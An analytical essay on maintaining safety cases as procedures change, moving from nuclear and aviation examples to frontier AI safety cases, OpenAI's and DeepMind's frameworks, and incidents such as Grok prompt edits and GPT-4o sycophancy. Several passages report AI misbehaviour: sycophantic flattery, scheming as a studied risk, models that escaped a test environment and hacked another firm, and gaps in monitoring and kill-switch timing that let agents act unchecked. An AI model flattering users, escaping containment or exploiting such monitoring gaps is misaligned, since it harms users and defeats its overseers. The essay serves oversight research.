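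*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, 2021) gives examples of leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, can give a warning before an accident, while lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, count harm that has already happened.

For the changeover claim, a leading indicator could be the slowest crew time in the last ten drills, with a threshold of 7.5 minutes. If one crew took eight minutes, the owner would reopen the claim even though that crew had finished with half a minute to spare. A crew that never makes a real changeover provides no lagging data, so the owner of a nuclear plant has to rely mostly on drills.

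The monitoring threshold should be stricter than the limit in the claim. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, says that the safety argument should never be invalid while the vehicle is in service, and that a crossed threshold can show when the argument needs an update. The argument can be updated before it becomes invalid only if the warning comes before the claim fails.

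### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes updating the whole argument while the system operates, and illustrates this with an example from aviation. Engineers identify the claims they are least sure of, monitor relevant data, analyse what the data mean for those claims, and respond by changing the system or the case. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts this with the traditional view, in which an argument that needs updating after operation must have been invalid from the start.

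Some versions attach a probability to a claim and revise it as data arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes one that uses Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new observations. In a simple Bayesian calculation, engineers treat the earlier evidence as a number of past attempts and add the new results. Suppose the earlier evidence is equivalent to one missed deadline in 100 attempts, and crews then miss two deadlines in 40 drills. The combined estimate is 3 in 140, or about 2.1 per cent, roughly double the earlier 1 per cent.

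This calculation can hide a divergence. If the owner lengthened the procedure before the 40 drills, the earlier 100 attempts were made under a procedure that crews no longer use. The new drills alone give a failure rate of 5 per cent, though 40 drills are too few for a precise estimate. Engineers should record which version of the procedure each result came from, and give older results less weight after a relevant change.

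*CUBICS* (2026), on software components that use machine learning, notes that most monitoring systems report only whether the system has broken a limit, not how likely it is to fail. Their information about conditions such as rain or darkness may also be uncertain. Quantifying confidence does not solve this by itself. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that the calculations give trustworthy results in practice, because their proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment.

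Researchers have also proposed dynamic safety cases for AI systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends the simpler measure of stating the model version, deployment context and capability level beyond which the case no longer holds.

### Comparing the written procedure with the work

Walk-throughs can reveal undocumented differences between the written procedure and actual practice. An observer watches an operator do the job, follows along in the written procedure, and notes any steps the operator skips, adds or reorders. The observer also records how long each step takes and looks for handwritten reminders or unofficial tools. For each difference, the owner decides whether to correct the practice or the procedure, and checks the claims linked to that step.

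In 1994 an observer at JCO could have seen workers using steel buckets before the manual allowed it, but only on the rare days when they were preparing uranium for Joyo. Workers may also follow the written steps more closely while someone is watching. Asking them how they would teach the job to a newcomer can reveal some of the habits they hide or no longer notice.

Ordinary audits often miss these differences because auditors read documents instead of watching the work. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave quotes Major Holden, a former railway inspector. Holden told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

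Operators can also help write the safety case. ONR reports that safety cases are often hard to use because the likely users had no part in writing or reviewing them, or because nobody tested them with those users.

### The Nimrod Review

Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the RAF Nimrod lost over Afghanistan is the best-known account of a safety case that failed in this way. Fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression, a danger the safety case should have identified. The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

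The aircraft's manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the RAF's operators and engineers at Kinloss, and officials signed it off during a slide presentation. According to Haddon-Cave, 40 per cent of the risks in it remained open or lacked proper controls, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nobody had treated the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as a warning. A safety performance indicator for leaks might have prompted somebody to look at the hot pipe, provided its threshold was not simply the number of leaks that people had come to accept.

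Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety". He listed failings that included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and audits that examined only the process. He was wary of GSN, having seen diagrams several yards long, and warned that complexity can give false comfort. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

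He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator it created after the review.

Advocates of safety cases reply that the review condemned a bad example, not the method. Hawkins cites Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. That finding is a good reason to do the work carefully, but it doesn't show that the work had to be a safety case. A competent hazard analysis in another format might have found the same leak and hot pipe.

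### Confirmation bias

Leveson raises a more fundamental objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a working paper that is one of the most prominent criticisms of safety cases. She argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. A regulator who reads their argument may adopt the same outlook instead of challenging it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

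Some assessors disagree. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) of the University of Bielefeld asked why civil aircraft assessors would not have the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post on the list, describes companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no sign of systematic bias in how assessors handle safety cases.

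These are personal observations, and an assessor who shares a bias is less likely to notice it. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left out the misleading alerts, which suggests another answer to Ladkin's question, that civil aerospace may have the problem too. If so, abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) support safety cases in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject criticisms that assume engineers write the case only after finishing the system.

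To counter the bias, Hawkins proposes that safety case authors look for reasons the argument could be wrong after they draft each level of it. They can then rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, give reasons for confidence, add an operational argument, or monitor the problem in use. In the insulin pump example, one challenge is evidence that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials in such pumps. The list of hazards omits these reactions, so the authors add them and a new safety claim.

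Authors who challenge their own work may overlook the same things again, so Hawkins also requires independent review. He uses the insulin pump as a simplified example to explain the method and leaves trials on more complex systems to future work.

### Evidence that the methods help

The evidence for safety cases in general is also thin. Habli and colleagues call it poor and note that the main study of how effective safety cases are relied on published literature and interviews. They describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite other studies that point to a lack of evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool. Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same effort. Such comparisons are difficult because companies rarely share their safety cases and nobody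 wants to pay for two approaches to the same system.

Recent work has introduced methods faster than it has measured their benefits. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations manage machine-learning systems, finds that studies of safety-critical uses share the goal of keeping evidence connected to how the system behaves. This does not establish that the methods prevent accidents, or even that they catch more divergences than a careful reviewer would.

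Researchers could test traceability without waiting for accidents. They could give two groups of reviewers the same past procedure changes, provide the links between steps and claims to only one group, and count how many affected claims each group finds. The changes at Salem and Prairie Island would suit this test because the NRC has published its reasons for objecting to them. The test would also need harmless changes, such as the extra steps for the post-accident sampling system, to check whether the links produce false alarms.

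## What AI safety cases assume about deployment

People can link a safety claim to a step in a runbook only if the safety case states its assumptions about how the system is run. For an AI system, these assumptions cover much more than the model. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, ties a safety case to "a particular training or deployment context". Much of that context can change within minutes, without retraining.

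### What the safety case holds fixed

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues divided a safety case for advanced AI into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope includes who can use the system and which safeguards are in place.

They illustrate this with an invented model that anyone with a free online account can use. An AI assistant watches for violations of the usage policy and flags them to a staff member. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The example is a sketch and doesn't specify what the staff member should do about a flagged violation or how quickly.

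The table lists the main conditions a safety case may assume will stay fixed. Any of them can change even if the company running the system does not retrain the model.

| Part of the deployment | Example of a change | What the change could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier moves its customers to a new version | Test results from the old version |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | An engineer edits the text | Tests of how often the model refuses harmful requests |
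| Tools | A developer connects the model to a web browser | A claim that the model cannot carry out an attack |
| Permissions | An administrator lets the model edit files it could previously only read | A limit on the damage from one mistake |
| Filters | Someone raises the score at which a filter blocks a request | The measured share of misuse that the filter stops |
| Monitoring | A team checks a smaller share of conversations to save money | A claim that staff will learn of misuse |
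| User group | The company opens a trial service to the public | An assumption that it has vetted the users |
| Staff response | A manager adds a step to the runbook | The time within which staff stop misuse |

The company that wrote the safety case may not control whether or when the model version changes, even though the version may seem the easiest of these to keep fixed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's model, which its owner may update without notice.

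Suppose an AI company's runbook requires staff to suspend an account within 30 minutes of an alert about a possible cyberattack. After several wrongful suspensions, a manager adds a step that has them phone the customer first. The model, prompt and filters stay the same, but at a weekend the call could delay a suspension by a day.

Whether the phone call affects the safety case depends on the type of argument the case makes. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. This argument does not rely on the suspension, so the phone call does not weaken it. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could help an attacker and relies on filters, monitoring and staff to prevent that. The 30-minute suspension is one of the actions this argument relies on, and the phone call changes it.

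Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes the flagging of violations in its scope, but it uses an inability argument, which does not depend on flagging. They suggest that safety cases for much more dangerous systems could argue that effective safeguards are in place. If developers do this, staff procedures will matter more as models become more capable.

Inability arguments are more exposed to changes in tools and prompts, because they work like a bounding analysis. Evaluators try hard to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model and, if they fail, assume that every weaker attempt would fail too. That assumption doesn't cover a better tool that somebody connects later. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, therefore treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Buhl and colleagues' sketch leaves a margin for some further training and for a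 year of better prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools over many steps. The added phone call would not reduce this margin, but once improvements use it up, the developer must write a new safety case.

### Proposals for keeping the case current

Buhl and colleagues called for research on how to handle updates after deployment. Carmen Cârlan, lead author of the 2021 review of safety case maintenance, and other colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI. Lee and colleagues describe the proposal as a semi-automated system that links claims to the state of the AI system and to safety performance indicators.

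The software would detect the phone call only if the company measured how long suspensions took and linked the result to a claim. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Because this is an inability argument, it offers little guidance on which staff actions to track.

In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* proposed connecting safety cases to frontier safety policies, the company-wide plans in which developers say how they will assess and reduce severe risks. Each would inform revisions to the other. No leading AI company had yet published a safety case. Linking the two would help if a company changed its policy, but a runbook sits several levels below the policy, and a runbook edit that left the policy unchanged would probably not prompt a review of either document.

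*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) deals more directly with staff. According to Lee and colleagues, its evidence includes the organisation's response plans as well as threat models and attempts to defeat the safeguards. It recommends revisiting assumptions continuously as threats, capabilities and the benefits of deployment change. Its example reasons to adapt the case include new routes to harm and newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The phone call should also be a reason to adapt the case, because it changes the response plan used as evidence. However, a team that watched only for outside threats like those in the examples could miss its own change to the plan.

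Lee and colleagues offer a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that the update went through formal change control, that the new version performs no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the safety indicators are within limits set in advance. An audit trail records who approved the revised case. They list updates to models, data, scaffolding and tools, but not to staff procedures. Elsewhere, however, they say that evidence should show that policies and monitoring remain effective over time.

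Lee and colleagues' test for comparing versions is too weak as worded, because it requires only "no statistically significant degradation". Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 4 of 200 test prompts and the new one to 8 of 200. The rate has doubled, but with so few failures the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Another of their patterns uses a better test, which requires the developer to show that any increase in risk stays below a limit chosen beforehand. With a limit of one percentage point, the new version would fail, because the observed increase is two points.

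They also describe a government pilot in which a model replaced one of the two people who scored bids for contracts. The safety claim compares the whole new process, one person assisted by AI, with the old process of two people. If the office later told the remaining reviewer to read only the bids that the model scores near the pass mark, most bids would get no human review. The comparison would no longer describe what the office does, even though nobody had changed the model, its prompt or the scoring rules. Only somebody who counted the reviewer's instructions as part of the system would recognise the new instruction as an update.

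In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). According to a 2026 review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind did not make clear whether this covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

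The reviewers' own model of the system has eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model. The others include the prompts, access controls, monitors, human reviewers and incident response. The reviewers also want the safety case to distinguish between the people who set the system's tasks, those who check its output, and those who can block an action or take the system offline.

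They recommend reassessing a case after model updates, jumps in capability, changes in deployment scope or new intelligence about threats. A runbook edit is not among these examples, but it would change one of the eleven components, so a reviewer using their model should notice that the system is different. DeepMind had limited its case to "immediate successors" of the model within four months. A short expiry date like this gives someone a chance to find an unreported edit at the next renewal, which could be up to four months after the edit was made.

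### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

Several of these proposals come from outside the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI described its own plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions.

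A safety case that covers operational practices can include runbooks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full implementation would be a large improvement on existing practice, but was unsure it would be enough.

By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and on isolating the model from other systems. After deployment, it relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, and on controls in the surrounding system.

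This arrangement accounts for the different risks one model can pose in different settings. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary, reports that employees may connect an internally deployed model to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A stage review can examine that wider access before the model receives it.

A review between stages does not cover changes made within a stage, such as another database connection or an extra step in the response to alerts. OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. To apply that standard to later changes, the company needs a way to learn about them between reviews.

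*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, August 2026) reported that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert was for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Even if these targets were met, an hour could pass between the concern and the pause. Adding a 20-minute approval would extend that to 80 minutes unless staff completed it within their 30 minutes.

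Outsiders may be able to notice some changes of this kind. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that assess AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they get access to monitoring systems, technical documentation and the engineers responsible. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI describing the assessments as complementing its safety cases, and argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors' assigned topics are alignment and safeguards, so they might find a divergence in a runbook by chance.

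### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind committed to safety cases in their company-wide safety policies, according to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post that gathers researchers' opinions. A commitment to write a safety case does not specify which later changes require revisiting it.

According to the external reviewers, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. DeepMind tests whether a model reaches an alert threshold for each level. If it does not, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the level either. The reviewers object that DeepMind is meanwhile working to improve some of the relevant abilities, such as planning and understanding other people's beliefs, because they also make a product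 more useful.

The added phone call would not bring the next capability test forward, which is reasonable because the call doesn't change what the model can do. If DeepMind also relied on people to stop misuse, it would need a separate trigger for changes in what those people do.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which METR has reviewed. A risk report can describe how staff respond at the time of writing, but somebody has to compare later procedures with that description.

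### Duties to update in Europe and California

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond the legal requirements in places.

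Under the governance framework, OpenAI uses a model report to record its risk assessment for each covered model, why it considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The report would be a natural place to state that staff must suspend an account within 30 minutes.

The table shows when OpenAI reconsiders these documents. The first two duties apply to models covered by the EU rules, and the annual assessment is for both the EU and California.

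| What OpenAI does | When | Would the added phone call count? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates the model report | When it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk is materially undermined | Yes, if somebody realises how much it weakens the safeguards |
| Decides whether to update the report on its most capable models | Every six months | Possibly not, because unchanged capabilities are enough reason to skip an update |
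| Runs a lighter evaluation of the model | May do so when it releases an updated model or suspects a material change in risk | Only if somebody suspects that the risk has changed |
| Assesses the governance framework | At least every 12 months | Only if it makes the framework inadequate or puts practice at odds with it |

OpenAI gives three examples of what could undermine a model report: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use or integration of the model, and a serious incident. It does not mention changes to staff procedures. The general criterion is broad enough to cover them, but editing a runbook produces no new test score that would draw attention to the change.

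The six-month check is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. That condition makes sense for an inability argument but not for a safeguards argument, where the risk can rise while the model stays the same. OpenAI can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

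OpenAI keeps its detailed steps for handling incidents in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI's governance framework describes how staff use the plan to detect, classify and investigate incidents, but it does not specify whether staff check the model reports when the plan changes. 10 CFR 50.59, which covers US nuclear plants, is more specific because it names operator actions and response times.

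The governance framework has a more formal change process. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates, and two boards or their committees receive the material ones. OpenAI publishes those material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. These rules apply only to the framework's text, so a team can change its practices without creating a public record.

Jenner & Block's client note *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (November 2025) calls California's SB 53 the first US law regulating developers of the most advanced AI models. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The catastrophic risks it covers are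 incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

When a company must follow its published framework, the framework's wording determines which procedure changes violate it. Adding a phone call that takes a day would break a promise to suspend dangerous accounts within 30 minutes, but it might not break a promise of "appropriate human review". This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, even though specific promises would make divergence easier to find. A company can also revise its framework before it changes its practice, which at least makes the change visible.

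### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of such a framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines models at this level as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risk before deploying them.

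The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process.

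OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

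California's attorney general declined to say whether the state was investigating. In November the state sued OpenAI over a different matter, a July incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked another firm. The suit alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

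The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI may have applied a reading it had always held, but outsiders could not check this because OpenAI explained it only with the release. If the wording was clear, the safety report in effect changed the framework without a revision.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. According to its *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not definitively measure long-range autonomy. The 2025 framework had listed it as a research category, for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests.

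The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes the lack of a definitive test more worrying, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy in question, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fail at long tasks. In its governance framework three months later, OpenAI said it had treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. The same caution about autonomy in February would have favoured adding the safeguards.

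Long-range autonomy also depends partly on deployment. Scaffolding that saves a model's progress and lets it retry failed steps may allow it to work unsupervised for longer. A proxy test that was accurate at release could therefore become inaccurate when the scaffolding changes, even if the model is still called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reopen an assessment when new data appear, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The new version would need to treat scaffolding changes as a reason to retest for an exemption based on limited autonomy to stay valid.

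## Human interventions in AI systems after the safety assessment

Changes to scaffolding usually reach users in planned releases, so the company can retest the model first. Staff also change the deployment when they respond to an incident or complaint, often with much less time to think. They may edit the system prompt, exempt some users from a filter, add a human check before an automatic response, or roll back or restart a service. Even when these changes are right, they can leave the company running a system it never assessed.

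The best-documented incidents involve OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok chatbot. No published safety case covered either system. The companies relied on other kinds of review, which in these incidents were either bypassed or proved incomplete.

### Editing a system prompt

Test results describe how a model behaves under a particular system prompt. Someone who edits one line of the prompt assumes that the rest of the model's behaviour will stay as it was in the tests.

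Early on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The edit directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, according to xAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that Grok's replies that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa.

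xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, and it said that whoever made this edit had got round it. The company did not disclose who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. It reversed the edit and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review.

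This was the second incident in about three months that xAI blamed on an unauthorised prompt change. The first was in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In July the company had to reverse prompt changes again, this time after Grok gave racist responses.

In May, xAI promised to prevent unreviewed edits to the prompt. If the July changes bypassed review, the promised checks were missing or did not work, and a company with that problem needs to control who can edit the prompt. If the changes did go through review, the reviewers did not foresee their effect. A company in that situation needs to run the edited prompt against a set of test questions before release, because even a careful reader may not be able to predict how a sentence will change a model's answers.

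It can also be hard to tell afterwards what an edit did. In May 2025 Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May edit was responsible. A company that reverses an edit without establishing whether it caused the problem may leave another cause in place.

### The GPT-4o patch and rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

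The update had passed a fairly thorough review. OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked its safety, had experts talk to it, and tried it with a small share of users. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but the trial users liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their response. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy.

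OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The same problem arises when a plant owner screens each new procedure step separately and never adds up the time all the steps take.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, initially gave a different explanation. He wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had "found an antidote" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as a conversation went on. The prompt and the training could both have contributed. OpenAI changed the prompt and then the model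 within about a day, so the public record doesn't show how much each fix achieved.

OpenAI's account describes its review process for new models but does not mention any review of the prompt patch. Staff may well have tested the patch, and they were right to act fast, since a full rollback took a day and they could change the prompt immediately. But the fastest intervention is also the most likely to go live with little testing, and this one gave a new prompt to a model whose behaviour had just surprised its developers.

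A rollback is assumed to return the service to a state the company has already assessed, which happens only if the company restores every component together. Suppose a company tested model 1 with prompt 1, released model 2 with prompt 2, patched that to prompt 3, and then restored model 1 but kept prompt 3. It would be running a model and prompt that it had never tested together. During a gradual rollback, some users would also still have model 2. To make a rollback reliable, the company can store the model version, prompt, filters and tool settings as one record and restore them all from it.

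OpenAI's first statement afterwards, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed better system prompts among the remedies. OpenAI later said it would treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when trial users liked the model. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let some volunteers try new versions early. These commitments mostly concern launches. OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and a prompt patch that reaches hundreds of millions of people would seem to count as a launch.

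### Restarting a service

Staff who restart a service assume that its safeguards will also restart, and in the right order. If the model starts answering four minutes before the monitor starts, an agent that makes 40 tool calls a minute can make 160 unmonitored calls. The service might also reload an old list of suspended accounts and let people back in whom staff had removed.

Operators may also assume that they can reverse a change as quickly as they made it. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI added a service to collect data on its own systems and make them more reliable. Four minutes later, the service had overloaded the software that manages OpenAI's clusters of computers. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but ChatGPT and other products remained degraded or unavailable from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m., according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*.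 The outage affected availability, and PYMNTS reports no harm to safety. But it shows that a runbook should allow more than a few minutes for a rollback, even if the cause is likely to be obvious. In response, OpenAI planned to introduce infrastructure changes in stages, with better monitoring.

A safeguard can fail open, which lets requests through when it is down, or fail closed, which blocks them. Failing closed protects the safety claim during a restart, but it turns every fault in the safeguard into an outage. Engineers may then add a bypass to the runbook to restore service. The bypass deserves the same review as removing the safeguard, because it has the same effect while in use.

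### Exempting users from a filter

Some people have good reasons to ask for what a filter blocks. A security researcher testing a company's defences may send many of the same requests as an attacker. AI companies, including Anthropic, therefore exempt some vetted users from certain filters. An exemption breaks the assumption that the filter applies to every user. For exempt accounts, the company relies on its vetting and on each account being used only by the person it vetted.

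The number of accounts exempted from a filter is a poor guide to how much the exemption matters. Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company exempts 1 per cent of its accounts. If those accounts send 20 per cent of such requests, the filter now stops 76 per cent of the total (0.95 × 0.8). Most of the additional requests that get through may be legitimate, but a safety case that relies on the 95 per cent figure would still need a new argument for the exempt group, based on how the company vets and monitors it.

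Exempt accounts are also worth stealing. If a company has 200 of them, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If three-quarters of the users needed the exemption only for a project that has since finished, removing their exemptions would leave 50 exempt accounts and lower the chance to about 40 per cent.

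An expiry date removes an exemption without anyone having to remember to do it. The software can put an account back behind the filter after, say, 90 days unless a named person renews the exemption and records why. The record should also state which filter the exemption covers, since a biologist who needs answers about viruses doesn't need help with hacking.

Staff inside AI companies often have much broader exemptions. Researchers who evaluate models frequently use "helpful-only" versions without the guardrails of the public ones, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. They need these versions because a model's refusal reveals little about whether it could have carried out the request. But the test environment's isolation must then replace the protection of the guardrails. Transformer also points out that a malicious employee,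 or an outsider who broke in, could misuse such a model.

### A human check before an automatic stop

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for stopping model workloads across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that public products have separate systems for taking a model down.

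Control Room gives each research job an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A stop order removes that permission, but it can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software keeps recent results in a temporary store, called a cache, and reuses them instead of requesting a new result each time. If Control Room goes down, it fails closed, so no research job gets any output.

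CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin when the stop order arrives. They therefore exclude the time a person or a monitoring system takes to decide. If an agent makes r tool calls a minute and the decision takes d minutes, the agent can make r(d + 35/60) calls before it stops. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical agent that makes 40 calls a minute.

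| Step before the stop order | Time until the agent stops | Tool calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| None; the monitor sends the order at once | 35 seconds | 23 |
| A person confirms the alert in 6 minutes | 6 minutes 35 seconds | 263 |
| A person confirms the alert in 20 minutes | 20 minutes 35 seconds | 823 |

If a safety case for this agent credited the automatic stop, somebody could later add the confirmation step to the runbook without changing Control Room. Every test of the equipment would still show a 35-second stop, but the agent could make eleven times as many calls before it was stopped, or 35 times as many if the reviewer was slow. The number of calls is only a rough measure of danger, because one call can delete a database and hundreds can only read files. An analyst who knows which calls the agent can make could count the harmful ones instead.

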